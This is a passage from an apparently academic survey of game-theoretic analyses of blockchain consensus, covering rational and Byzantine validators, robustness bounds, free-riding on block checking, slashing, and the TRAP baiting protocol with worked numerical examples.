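Without other conditions, a synchronous network needs more than 3(k + t) nodes, which is the classical limit with every rational node counted as Byzantine. Knowing that some nodes are rational rather than Byzantine helps a designer who also knows what those nodes want and can threaten to take it away. The proofs that fewer nodes are not enough rely on the classical impossibility results for Byzantine agreement. They use games in which players profit from acting faulty exactly when agreement is impossible. They show that, with fewer nodes, some games cannot be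 played without the mediator, though others might be.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite n > k + 2t as the synchronous bound, which comes from the 2006 paper and depends on all four conditions in the table. The 2007 paper improved it to n > k + t, which allows all but one node to deviate, provided that the nodes know one another's public keys beforehand, as registered validators usually do. But without a punishment strategy, the expected running time grows as ε shrinks and also depends on how much the players have at stake.

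For asynchronous networks, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite n > 3(k + t), which is correct only if a small error is acceptable. Exact results require n > 4(k + t), and Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that this bound cannot be improved in general. Asynchronous networks need more nodes because a silent node may just be slow, and the others have to continue without it. An attacker who controls the delays can therefore shut out honest nodes in addition to using its own faulty ones.

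Punishment is also harder to arrange in an asynchronous network, because a node may wait forever for a message and never get to punish anyone. The 2018 paper solves this by letting each player leave a will, with instructions that someone carries out if communication never ends. If the rules instead impose a default move on players who never finish, the bounds that rely on punishment hold only if that move is itself a punishment.

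### Robustness in actual blockchain protocols

Zappalà, Belotti and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Framework for Analyzing Blockchains Robustness*, applied these definitions to deployed systems and found that hardly any protocol is immune. Lightning, a network for fast payments on top of Bitcoin, is an example. Two users open a payment channel by signing a series of documents in turn. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the channel opens and 0 if either refuses to sign. One user's refusal therefore lowers the other's payoff, so the procedure is not 1-immune, even though the other user loses nothing it had before.

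Zappalà and his co-authors introduced t-weak-immunity, under which nodes that follow the protocol never end up worse off than before they joined. Tendermint, a protocol in which a committee votes on blocks, meets this standard as long as fewer than a third of its nodes are Byzantine. Bitcoin fails it with even one Byzantine node, because even a small miner has some chance of building a longer chain and reversing a payment. Opening a Lightning channel meets the standard, but closing one does not, because a partner who does nothing can leave the other unable to recover its coins.

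The paper's proposed fix for closing a channel shows how the two goals can conflict. Each user publishes its own closing document without waiting for the other, so nobody loses coins. But under the paper's payoffs, a user who expects the partner to publish gets 1 by waiting and only 1/2 by publishing too. Both users publishing is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although the paper's summary lists it as resilient.

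The paper also proves that if one protocol is k-resilient and another is k′-resilient, playing both is resilient up to the smaller of k and k′, and the same is true of weak immunity. This lets designers analyse a complex system piece by piece, as long as the pieces are independent and their payoffs add up. A single deposit that backs two protocols would break that assumption.

More seriously, Zappalà and colleagues call a protocol (k, t)-robust if it is k-resilient and t-weak-immune, but they check the two properties separately and don't consider what rational nodes would do during a Byzantine attack. Under this looser definition, Tendermint with 100 validators is (33, 33)-robust, even though 33 Byzantine validators and one rational validator can fork it, as calculated earlier. Their game also excludes this attack because players can choose whether to check a block and whether to vote, but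 cannot sign two conflicting blocks.

### What if sending a message costs something?

In *Regret-freedom isn't free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) argue that the original definition has the opposite weakness of demanding too much. A (k, t)-robust strategy must be the best choice against every possible Byzantine behaviour, so a rational node can never regret it afterwards. They compare this with deciding whether to insure a car. Insurance is a good buy if somebody steals the car, a waste of money if nobody does, and an even worse choice if an eccentric millionaire turns out to be paying $1,000,000 to people without it. No decision is best in all three cases, but people still make sensible decisions about insurance.

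Their proof concerns any system in which nodes must communicate to achieve something useful, each message costs its sender and receiver a small amount γ, and senders cannot prove that they sent anything. It takes four steps:

1. If the protocol achieves anything, some node x must at some point send a message to another node z before receiving any.
2. Suppose z is Byzantine and crashed before the start.
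3. If x had sent nothing to z, the result would have been the same for everyone and x would have saved γ.
4. Sending was therefore not the best response to this Byzantine behaviour, so the protocol is not (k, t)-robust.

Weaker versions of the requirement do not help much. If x knows in advance which nodes are Byzantine but not what they will do, rational nodes never contact them in any equilibrium. If x knows what Byzantine nodes will do but not which nodes they are, the proof still works whenever they crash at the start. Wong and colleagues point out that Abraham and colleagues avoided the problem by studying games in which utility depends only on the outcome, not on how much nodes communicate.

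Wong and colleagues propose that rational nodes should do what is best given their beliefs about Byzantine behaviour. One option is to expect the worst, as rational nodes do in the BAR model. They test this option on a game in which nodes exchange messages in every round, and a node earns a benefit b whenever enough others send to it. Each node keeps sending to those that have never failed to send to it, and gives up entirely once more than t others have failed. A node that saves a message by skipping an honest partner must expect t Byzantine nodes to skip the same partner, which would make the partner give up and the whole system collapse within two rounds.

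With 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, and players who value the next round at 99% of the current one, the formula shows that this threat is enough if b is about 200γ. That is barely more than the 198γ a node spends sending messages to the other 99 and receiving theirs.

The other option is to assign probabilities to what Byzantine nodes might do. In a variant of the game, nodes expect some others either to crash or to cooperate only with those that cooperated before. If a node sees only a 10% chance that there are exactly 33 Byzantine nodes and that the partner it skips is honest, the benefit that guarantees cooperation rises to about 1,400γ. This may not be the smallest sufficient benefit, but the increase shows how much the guarantee depends on nodes' beliefs, which a protocol designer cannot observe. Having nodes expect the worst avoids assigning probabilities but can make the proof trivial,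 which is the problem McMenamin and colleagues raised.

Blockchain researchers mostly answer the objection by treating messages as free. *CoBRA* ignores the cost of voting, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe cheap talk as communication of negligible cost. This is reasonable when the danger is theft. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli note that attackers double-spent $5.6 million on Ethereum Classic in 2020, and the bandwidth for a few votes is trivial by comparison. Under the ε version, the contradiction in the proof above disappears if ε is larger than everything a node could save on messages, because x gains at most γ by staying silent.

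Ignoring gains smaller than ε works less well when the danger is laziness. A node that skips its work saves only a little, but it loses nothing if enough others do theirs. An ε large enough to cover the cost of messages would also cover this saving, so the deviation would be ignored even though every rational node has the same reason to make it.

### Other ways to define success

Several other standards ask for less than robustness, or for something different.

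In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players assign probabilities to what they cannot see and update them as the game goes on, and each player's strategy must be best given its beliefs at every point. This rules out empty threats. In the secret-sharing protocol, stopping for good also hurts the nodes that stop, so perfect Bayesian equilibrium, unlike Nash equilibrium, requires that stopping still be their best choice when the time comes. But it considers only one deviator at a time, and it leaves players fairly free to believe anything after an event that should never have happened. The closely related sequential equilibrium restricts such beliefs more tightly and can be combined with protection against coalitions. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that players in an asynchronous network can replace a mediator under this standard if n > 4k and no nodes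 are Byzantine.

Strict incentive compatibility in expectation means that following the protocol earns a rational node strictly more on average than any alternative. This standard suits the model of McMenamin and colleagues, in which rational nodes choose at random between equally good strategies, because no alternative can tie with following the protocol. It covers only individual nodes unless the definition adds groups. Cheating may also be unprofitable on average but very profitable in the rare rounds when a node proposes a valuable block, so the calculation has to use what the node knows when it acts.

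The price of malice measures damage rather than incentives. It is the total cost to society in the worst equilibrium with t Byzantine nodes, divided by the cost in the worst equilibrium with none. If selfish nodes alone produce a cost of 120, and adding three Byzantine nodes raises it to 150, the price of malice is 1.25. This makes designs easy to compare, but the same ratio could mean that everyone loses a little or that one merchant loses everything, and it does not show whether the chain forked. Zappalà and colleagues reject measures of this kind because such measures summarise outcomes without showing where the risks are.

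Weak dominance requires no assumptions about what nodes believe others will do. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. A designer can try to show that for every strategy that harms the system, some harmless strategy weakly dominates it. Rational nodes may then deviate in harmless ways, and the argument holds whatever Byzantine nodes do, because weak dominance covers all behaviour by other players. However, the argument has to treat a coalition as one player, and if a harmful and a harmless strategy always give the same payoff, a rational node may choose the harmful one.

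In the four-node example, R earns more by following if M follows, and more by signing twice if M signs twice. Raising R's stake from 10 coins to 25 makes following the better choice whatever M does, as long as the designer was right that R cannot double-spend more than 25 coins. Signing twice would then earn 25 − 25 = 0 if M also signs twice and −25 if M does not, while following earns 1 either way.

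## Will profit-seeking validators check blocks and vote?

A stake of 25 coins would stop R from signing two blocks, but it would not make R check the block it does sign. Validators are supposed to check that a block is valid before voting, but checking takes computing work, and nobody can see whether a validator has done it. If enough others check, a validator can skip the work, vote anyway and collect the same reward, which economists call free-riding. Every validator can reason the same way, so it is possible that nobody checks.

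Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues model this choice as a game between rational and Byzantine committee members. They show that rational validators may fail to check blocks or vote even when there are few Byzantine nodes.

### The committee game

A committee of n members, t of them Byzantine, has to agree on one block. Rational members know how many Byzantine members there are, but not who they are. The members are numbered from 1 to n, and member r proposes a block in round r. Each round has two phases:

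1. In the propose phase, the proposer sends its block to everyone. Each member then decides whether to check the block, at a cost C.
2. In the vote phase, each member decides whether to send a vote for the block, at a cost c. If the block collects q votes, the committee accepts it and the game ends. Otherwise the next member proposes.

When a block passes, each member that voted for it earns a reward R. (R here is an amount of money, not the bribed validator in the four-node example.) If that block is invalid, every rational member also loses κ, whether it voted or not, because the chain's reputation suffers and the members hold its coins. The model assumes κ > R > C > c.

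The protocol requires members to check every block and vote only for valid ones. Byzantine members are assumed to propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones. The 2019 preprint conjectures that this is the most harmful thing they can do. *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, a later working paper by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, instead gives Byzantine members explicit preferences. Their first choice is for the committee to accept an invalid block, and their second is for it to accept no block.

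For example, suppose a committee of ten has three Byzantine members. Checking costs 5 coins, voting costs 1, the reward is 10, and an invalid block costs each rational member 50.

### Voting without looking

Suppose first that q = 3, so the Byzantine members can pass an invalid block by themselves. A rational member cannot stop that block by checking it. Nor does a valid block need its vote, because the other six rational members are enough. Its choice affects only its own costs and reward. The first proposer is Byzantine with probability 3/10, so every strategy carries the same expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15 coins:

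| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Vote without checking | 10 − 1 − 15 = −6 |
| Check, and vote only if the block is valid | −5 + 0.7 × (10 − 1) − 15 = −13.7 |
| Do nothing | −15 |

All rational members therefore vote without checking, although they expect to lose money by taking part. In general, an unchecked vote earns R − c − (t/n)κ and doing nothing earns −(t/n)κ, so voting is better whenever the reward exceeds the cost of a vote. The committee accepts the first block it sees, valid or not, whenever t ≥ q and there are at least q + 1 rational members.

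Raising the quorum above t prevents the Byzantine members from approving a block on their own, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose q = 6 and the other six rational members vote without checking. An invalid block then gets nine votes, including three from the Byzantine members. The seventh rational member still cannot stop it by checking, so the payoffs in the table and the best choice stay the same.

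*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) added this equilibrium to the model for q < n − t − 1. The working paper extends it to q < n − t, which covers the example, provided that κ is at least n − 1 times the cost of making a block. One Byzantine member is enough to cause the failure, because when its turn comes it can propose an invalid block and the rational members will vote for it without checking.

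### Not voting at all

With q = 6 there is also an equilibrium in which the chain stops. Suppose a rational member expects no other rational member to vote. If it votes, a valid block gets only one vote and an invalid block gets at most four, so the block fails and the member wastes a coin. Every rational member therefore does better not to vote.

If t were 5, one extra vote could complete a quorum, but only for an invalid block. Casting that vote would earn the validator 10 coins and cost it 50, so it would still not vote.

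This is a coordination failure. All seven rational members would gain if they voted together, but none gains by voting alone. Refunding the cost of a vote would remove the reason for staying silent, and a protocol can do this because votes are visible. It cannot do the same for the cost of checking a block, because a member could claim the refund without checking the block.

The working paper shows that everybody following the prescribed protocol is not an equilibrium if q > t + 1. Suppose all the other rational members check. An invalid block then has three Byzantine votes, and one careless vote makes four, short of the six it needs. A member that skips the check in round 1 saves 5 coins and wastes on average only 0.3 coins on votes for invalid blocks.

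Requiring more votes does not make rational members check blocks. With q = 7, a valid block needs every rational member's vote, so each has a reason to vote. But if one of them votes without checking, an invalid block still gets only four of the seven votes it needs, so none of them has a reason to check.

### Making each check matter

A member is pivotal if its own action can decide whether a block passes. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues found an equilibrium that makes members pivotal by letting some others vote without checking. Members 1 to n − q + t + 1 check, and the remaining q − t − 1 vote for whatever they receive. In the example, members 1 to 8 check while 9 and 10 do not. The game then runs as follows:

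1. An invalid block gets three Byzantine votes and at most two unchecked ones, from members 9 and 10. That makes five, one short of the quorum.
2. If one of members 1 to 8 votes without checking, the block may reach six votes and pass.
3. A valid block gets the votes of all seven rational members and passes at once.
4. If the blocks of rounds 1, 2 and 3 all fail, the members conclude that the three Byzantine members proposed them. Member 4 must then be rational, so they all vote for its block without checking.

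The committee therefore accepts only valid blocks, and does so by round t + 1 at the latest.

Whether members 1 to 8 check depends on κ. In round 3, for example, two Byzantine members have already proposed, so one remains among the other eight. If it is member 3, the current proposer, then 9 and 10 are both rational and will vote without checking, and one more unchecked vote completes the quorum. Skipping the check saves 5 coins but loses κ with probability 1/8, so checking is better if κ is above 40. The general theorem also covers the earlier rounds and requires κ above about 42.9.

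The reward R must also be at least 8.14 coins, because a member who does nothing in round 1 saves the 5-coin cost of checking but gives up R − 1 coins with probability 0.7. The example meets both conditions.

The payoffs depend on how long the game is likely to last. Let φ(r) be the number of checks that a checking member still expects to make when round r begins. Then

φ(r) = 1 + [(t − r + 1)/(n − r + 1)] · φ(r + 1), with φ(t) = 1.

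The fraction is the probability that the current proposer is Byzantine, in which case the game continues. With three Byzantine members out of ten, φ(3) = 1, φ(2) = 1 + 2/9 ≈ 1.222 and φ(1) = 1 + 0.3 × 1.222 ≈ 1.367. Members who vote without checking follow the same recursion for the number of votes they send, ψ, except that it runs one round longer, with ψ(t + 1) = 1. This gives ψ(1) = 1.375. The expected payoffs are then

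- R − c − φ(1)C = 10 − 1 − 6.83 ≈ 2.2 for members who check, and
- R − ψ(1)c = 10 − 1.375 ≈ 8.6 for members who do not.

The recursion treats the first proposer as Byzantine with probability 3/10. A rational member knows that it is not Byzantine, so it should assign a probability of 3/9 to any other member being Byzantine. Using 3/9 lowers the first payoff to about 1.9 and leaves the second at about 8.6.

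The checkers do most of the work and earn about a quarter as much. A protocol could spread the burden by changing the members' order from block to block.

A more serious weakness is that this equilibrium gives up the committee's safety margin to create the incentive. If four members are Byzantine instead of three, and all four are among members 1 to 8, an invalid block passes with their votes plus those of members 9 and 10, even though every checker did its job. If everyone checked, the attackers would need six members.

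Having too few Byzantine members is also a problem. With only two, an invalid block gets at most four votes. If one checker votes without checking, it gets five, still too few for it to pass, so no checker is pivotal and all of them have a reason to stop checking. Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, object that the scheme requires members to know exactly how many of each type there are. The working paper assumes instead that members know only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine members. A checker is then pivotal only if the actual number reaches that limit, so the less likely this is, the larger κ has to be.

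The working paper also assumes that proposing a block costs as much as checking one, which brings back free-riding, this time on proposing. Once t + 1 rounds have begun, every remaining proposer is rational and would rather vote for someone else's block than pay to make one. Nobody proposes until round n, when the last member has no one left to wait for. In the example, a committee whose first three proposers were Byzantine would get its block in round 10 instead of round 4.

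The authors suggest two ways to bring about the good equilibrium. The protocol could instruct only members numbered below a cutoff to check blocks, and members who expect others to follow the instructions would follow them too. Or it could set q = t + 1, which is 4 in the example, so that every rational member is pivotal whenever a Byzantine member proposes, and all the rational members check.

### Penalties for careless votes

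The version published in a finance journal, *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2024), adds slashing: members who vote for an invalid block lose stake if the committee accepts it. If the amount they can lose is limited, free-riding still leads to invalid blocks in equilibrium. The article proposes a protocol change under which the committee produces only valid blocks in equilibrium.

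The payoffs of the original game give an idea of what "limited" means. Suppose that everybody else votes without checking, that a block is invalid with probability p, and that a member who voted for an invalid block loses s. An unchecked vote now costs an extra ps on average. Checking costs C and also gives up the reward on invalid blocks. Checking is therefore better only if

s > R − c + C/p.

The rarer invalid blocks are, the larger the penalty needed to make validators check for them. With p = 0.3, as in the first round of the example, the penalty has to exceed 25.7 coins. If only one block in a thousand is invalid, it has to exceed 5,009 coins, or about 500 rewards.

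When q > t + 1, a penalty that applies only when an invalid block passes cannot make "everybody checks" an equilibrium, however large the penalty is. If everybody else checks, invalid blocks do not pass, so a voter who skips checking never incurs the penalty. Such a penalty can still break the equilibrium in which nobody checks.

Reynouard and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium among rational members who, as in the BAR model, expect the worst from the Byzantine ones. They find that following the standard voting protocol is almost never such an equilibrium. Fining members for observed deviations, such as votes for invalid blocks, makes honest checking an equilibrium that still holds after small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational members. If the protocol also includes deliberate errors, the equilibrium holds after any change up to a given limit.

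The deliberate errors matter because a fine for approving invalid blocks deters nobody if there are no invalid blocks. Suppose the protocol plants an invalid block in one of every hundred proposals and all the other committee members check. With the costs above, a member who doesn't check saves 5 coins per proposal and pays the fine once every hundred proposals, so the fine has to be about 500 coins to deter this. Planting one in ten would reduce the fine to about 50 coins, but each planted block uses up a round in which the committee could have accepted a valid one.

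Reynouard and colleagues also consider whether rational members could police each other without fines by refusing to approve blocks for a while after someone votes carelessly. They conclude this would not last, because Byzantine members could trigger the punishment at will by pretending to be lazy. Free-riding is the only equilibrium stable against all such variations unless the protocol is changed.

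All of this assumes that a penalty, once due, is actually collected, which is a separate problem.

### Paying the voters or paying everyone

In the games so far, only members who voted for the accepted block earn a reward. *Rational Behaviors in Committee-Based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) compares this with paying the whole committee whenever it produces a block. To simplify the game, the paper considers only the first round and assumes that all members are rational. Invalid blocks occur only when a proposer's software makes one without the proposer noticing. The table applies the paper's results to a committee of ten with a quorum of six.

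| | Only voters are paid | All members are paid |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks are always valid | Nobody votes, or all ten vote | Nobody votes, or exactly six vote |
| Blocks are sometimes invalid | Nobody votes; or all ten vote unchecked; or five check and five vote unchecked | Nobody votes; or one checks, five vote unchecked and four do nothing |

Nobody voting is an equilibrium in every case, so neither scheme prevents a coordination failure. But paying everyone removes the equilibrium in which all members vote without checking. If more than six vote, any one of them can stay silent and still be paid. If exactly six vote without checking, any one of them can stop invalid blocks by starting to check, and will do so if κ ≥ R − c + C/p. This is the same threshold as for slashing, because losing κ affects a pivotal member in the same way as a fine. The equilibria with checking in the other column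 need the same condition.

Paying everyone also lowers the committee's costs. If one block in ten is invalid, checking and voting cost the committee an average of 34.5 coins in the five-and-five equilibrium, compared with 10.9 when one member checks, five vote and four do neither. The total reward is the same in both cases.

The savings come from removing every spare vote and check. If one of the six active members goes offline, the block fails, whereas a committee in which all ten vote can lose four and still pass it. A single Byzantine member among the four idle ones could add its vote to the five cast without checking and pass an invalid block. So although the scheme is efficient when everyone is rational, it is a poor choice for a committee that may contain Byzantine members.

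The working paper compares its results with Fooladgar and colleagues' analysis of Algorand, a blockchain that shared its reward among all participants whether or not they did their work. Following the protocol was not an equilibrium there either. Fooladgar and colleagues proposed paying only participants who follow the protocol. This works in their model because the protocol can detect who follows it, but it would not work for checks that nobody can observe.

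### Leaders who write to only some members

In the committee game, rational members know what Byzantine members will do and can calculate how often they will do it. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) instead assumes that rational nodes cannot put probabilities on Byzantine behaviour. The rational nodes are averse to this ambiguity, so they judge each choice by the worst that the Byzantine nodes could do. Each node also decides using only the messages it has received, which may differ from what others received.

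This makes accepting a block riskier. Suppose a node in the committee of ten has received six votes. Three of those votes may come from Byzantine members who sent nothing to anyone else. In the worst case, the other nodes have seen only three votes and will not accept the block, and a node that accepts it alone may lose.

Halaburda, He and Li work out all the equilibria of their game. In some of them, a rational leader withholds its message from some of the nodes in order to reach consensus, whereas an honest leader in a traditional protocol always writes to everyone. One explanation is that nodes accept a message only if they take it as a sign that enough others will accept too, and which pattern of messages counts as that sign depends on what they expect. If they expect a leader to write only to certain nodes, the leader gains nothing by writing to more.

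In this model, a rational leader may skip some nodes, so a designer who sees this behaviour cannot be sure that the leader is Byzantine. A rule that punished the leader for it could destroy a working equilibrium. Much of the classical theory relies on a simple link between a node's behaviour and its type, which does not hold in this model.

### When the assumptions fail

The committee game assumes that messages always arrive on time, that a proposer sends everyone the same block, and that members choose separately. The first two assumptions are explicit and keep agreement out of the problem, so that the analysis can focus on validity and liveness. But the results are sensitive to all three.

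If messages can be late, the reasoning in round 4 can be wrong. Suppose member 1 is rational but its block arrives too late, and members 2, 3 and 4 are Byzantine. After three failed rounds, the other rational members wrongly conclude that all three Byzantine members have had their turn. They vote for member 4's invalid block without checking it, and it passes with nine votes.

Delays also reduce the reward for working. On chains such as Ethereum and Cosmos, a voter is paid only if its vote is included in a block, so it can lose the reward because of a slow connection or a hostile proposer. In the example, if a fifth of a member's votes went unpaid, its expected reward would fall from 10 coins to 8. That is below the 8.14 it needs, so it would stop both checking and voting.

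If Byzantine members can send conflicting messages, the example committee can fork. Two quorums of six out of ten may share only two members, and the three Byzantine members could sign both blocks. Preventing this takes a quorum of seven, but the theorem behind the good equilibrium requires q < n − t, and n − t, the number of rational members, is also seven. The same conflict arises in every committee of the smallest classical size, n = 3t + 1 with a quorum of 2t + 1, if it contains as many Byzantine members as it was built to tolerate. With two Byzantine members out of ten, a quorum of seven both prevents forks and satisfies the theorem's condition.

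Setting q = t + 1 is a worse remedy. It gives every member a reason to check blocks, but it makes the chain unsafe in any network where messages can be slow. With a quorum of four out of ten, two groups with no member in common could each accept a different block while messages between them were delayed, even if nobody signed twice.

Rational members who can collude could escape the equilibrium in which nobody votes, since any six of them would gain by voting together. But they could also agree to skip their checks and not report one another. Reynouard and colleagues find that fines deter such groups in a single round if part of the fine goes to the accuser. When the game repeats, the group can retaliate by excluding the accuser from later deals, so accusing may no longer be profitable.

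The good equilibrium is most vulnerable to a deal between a rational member and a Byzantine one. The equilibrium works because an invalid block falls one vote short of the quorum, so if members 9 and 10 are rational, a Byzantine proposer has to buy only one vote. The seller would lose at most 50 coins by selling, so a bribe slightly above 50 is always enough. The invalid block costs the seven rational members 350 coins in total.

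## Can rewarding traitors stop a coalition from forking the chain?

A Byzantine node that buys votes for a fork has to trust the sellers not to expose the plan. TRAP, a protocol by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, undermines that trust by paying a rational node more to expose a planned fork than the node would earn from it.

### How the trap works

TRAP is built for committees in which fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, so f is the largest whole number below n/3 and a quorum is n − f. Every node first locks a deposit L. The nodes then run an existing consensus protocol that has accountability: if honest nodes reach different results, they eventually hold signed evidence against at least f + 1 nodes. In TRAP, the result of this vote is only a pre-decision, which nobody may act on yet. A further phase turns it into a decision:

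1. Each node encrypts one message and sends it to everyone. The message contains either the hash of the block the node pre-decided or, if the node has any, proofs of fraud, which are conflicting messages signed by the same nodes. The nodes send it by reliable broadcast, a procedure that ensures that all honest nodes receive the same message from a sender or none of them receives one.
2. A node that has received n − f encrypted messages sends everyone a list of them, again by reliable broadcast.
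3. A node that has received n − f lists publishes the key to its own message.
4. If n − f of the decrypted messages contain the same hash, the nodes accept that block.
5. If valid proofs of fraud appear instead, the nodes ignore everyone the proofs expose and hold one more vote to pick a winner at random from the traitors who supplied them. The winner receives f × L. All other exposed nodes lose their deposits, including the traitors who were not picked. The nodes then choose one of the two conflicting blocks by a fixed rule, or merge them.

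A traitor first signs both blocks with the rest of the coalition, so that two groups of honest nodes pre-decide different blocks. It then withholds its message in step 1. If enough traitors do this, neither group can complete a quorum, and the fork stalls while the traitors collect from both groups the certificates they need as proof.

The encryption stops a traitor's partners from copying the betrayal. If Byzantine nodes could detect a betrayal in advance, they could submit the same proofs and claim the reward, which might deter rational nodes from betraying the coalition. In TRAP, a betrayal looks like any other message until the keys are released. By then it is too late to copy the message, because a node counts as a traitor only if its message appears on at least f + 1 of the lists from step 2.

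The reward costs honest nodes nothing because it comes from the deposits of exposed nodes. Any fork exposes at least f + 1 nodes, and at least f of them lose their deposits. A group of rational nodes therefore cannot profit by staging a fork and exposing itself, since its members would lose at least as much as the winner gained.

### Why a rational node would betray

In a committee of 100 with f = 33, a coalition of 32 Byzantine and two rational nodes is just large enough to fork. If a successful fork steals G = 10,000 coins, each rational node's share, G/k, is 5,000. With a deposit of 160 coins, the reward is 33 × 160 = 5,280. The table shows what one rational node earns.

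| | The other rational node joins the fork | The other rational node betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Join the fork | 5,000 | −160 |
| Betray | 5,280 | 2,560 on average |

Each node does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so betraying strictly dominates joining. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer both joining to both betraying, but neither can rely on the other.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call this kind of arrangement a baiting strategy. It is a punishment strategy that needs help from at least m rational members of the coalition, who must earn at least as much by helping as by doing anything else. A baiting strategy is strong if a coalition of only rational nodes cannot gain from it as a group.

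A single traitor is enough in the example because the coalition has no members to spare. In general, the coalition can still fork after m members leave if the honest nodes can be divided into two groups that each reach a quorum with the members who remain. Both groups together have n − k − t nodes, so the fork fails if

2(n − f − (k + t − m)) > n − k − t, which means m > (k + t − n)/2 + f.

With 39 rational and 10 Byzantine nodes, m has to exceed 7.5, so it takes eight traitors. Each has a one-in-eight chance of the reward and otherwise loses its deposit. Betraying is therefore worth L(f − m + 1)/m on average, and this exceeds a share of G/k if

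L > G × m / (k(f − m + 1)).

For G = 10,000 the deposit must exceed 78.9 coins. The next table uses 80 coins, which makes the reward 2,640.

| Other rational members who betray | Join the fork | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 256 | 0 at best |
| 7 | 256 | 260 on average |
| 8 | −80 | 222 on average |

The figures for joining hold only if nobody claims the traitors' shares. If the 32 remaining rational members split all the loot in the second row, each would get 313 coins, and the deposit would have to be about 96.

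Betraying no longer dominates, because a member who expects fewer than seven others to betray should join the fork. If all 39 members expect the others to be loyal to the coalition, all 39 are right to be loyal. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli treat betrayal as dominant because members must commit before seeing what the others do, but a member's best choice still depends on what they expect the others to do. Srivastava and Gujar prove a similar result for repeated votes. When k + t > f + 2, which is exactly when one traitor can no longer stop a fork, supporting the fork is also a Nash equilibrium. They argue that rational nodes will prefer this equilibrium because it pays them all more. Rewarding traitors is therefore most effective against coalitions that are barely large enough to fork.

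### How large a coalition can TRAP survive?

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that TRAP is ε-(k, t)-robust if

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

The condition n > 2(k + t) means that most nodes must be honest. Otherwise, some honest nodes could accept a block before hearing about the fraud, and latecomers could appear on enough lists to pass as traitors.

The other condition ensures that enough potential traitors are in contact with both sides of the fork. Each group of honest nodes needs at least (n − f) − (n − k − t)/2 messages from the coalition. Subtracting the t Byzantine nodes and half the rational ones leaves n/2 − f − t/2, which the proof requires to be at least m. Substituting the formula for m gives n > k/2 + t + 2f. Since f is about n/3, this becomes n > 3k/2 + 3t.

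The table applies the bound to a committee of 100. The deposits are the smallest that work for the coalition in that row.

| Byzantine nodes | Rational nodes TRAP allows | Rational nodes allowed if they count as Byzantine | Traitors needed | Deposit per node, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 23 | 8 | 0.79% |
| 20 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 1.00% |
| 30 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.04% |
| 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.52% |

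Since nobody knows k and t in advance, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a deposit slightly above G/f, which covers every coalition within the bound. For 100 nodes, that is about 3% of G per node, or about three times G in total.

With seven nodes, the bound allows two rational nodes and one Byzantine node, since 3 + 3 = 6. The paper's introduction gives the example of one rational and two Byzantine nodes, which fails because 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 exceeds 7. The two node counts in that example appear to be swapped.

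### Is there a way to do it without traitors?

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that some baiting strategy is necessary under partial synchrony once the coalition has more than f members:

1. A quorum can be at most n − f, so a coalition of more than f nodes can fork the chain, as M and R did in the four-node example.
2. The fork fails only if at least m members refuse to take part.
3. By assumption, a successful fork pays rational nodes more than agreement does. At least m of them therefore need something better than a share of the loot, and a strategy that offers it is a baiting strategy.

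Step 3 assumes that the fear of losing a deposit does not already make the fork unprofitable. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) makes this explicit. If punishment can cost a member at most P and agreement is worth 1, a fork that pays each member G/k is still attractive whenever G > k(P + 1), so for any fixed limit on punishment, a large enough gain makes the fork worthwhile.

Slashing alone could still work if the deposits can grow with the gain and the protocol can always collect them. In the example with two rational nodes, slashing alone would need a deposit of about 5,000 coins, while TRAP needs 152. TRAP needs a smaller deposit because one traitor collects the deposits of 33 others. It also acts before anyone accepts a conflicting block, so the coalition has no time to take the money and withdraw its stake.

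### What if faulty nodes can only crash?

Some protocols guard only against crashes, which are easier to tolerate than Byzantine behaviour. A crash node follows the protocol until it stops for good. Under partial synchrony, such a protocol can survive fewer than n/2 crashes among its n nodes. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that a protocol designed to tolerate that many crashes cannot withstand even one rational node unless the protocol has a baiting strategy.

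A five-node protocol that must survive two crashes has to accept a block with three votes. A single rational node can then fork the chain by signing one block with two of the other nodes and a conflicting block with the remaining two, which gives each block three votes. In general, without baiting (rewarding coalition members who betray the others), no protocol can tolerate t crashes and k rational nodes if k + 2t ≥ n. This result does not rule out protocols that use baiting, but in the five-node case a lone forker has no partner to betray and no partner's deposit to win.

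The same paper translates results between the two kinds of fault. A protocol that tolerates s Byzantine nodes also tolerates s rational nodes and s crash nodes together. A Byzantine node can either sign twice or go silent, and in the translation a rational node does the first and a crash node does the second. In a committee of four with a quorum of three, one rational node may sign twice while one crash node stops, but a fork would need two double-signers. More generally, a (k, t)-robust protocol tolerates k + t rational nodes together with t crash nodes. For TRAP with 100 nodes, tolerance of 39 rational and 10 Byzantine nodes therefore implies tolerance of 49 rational and 10 crash nodes.

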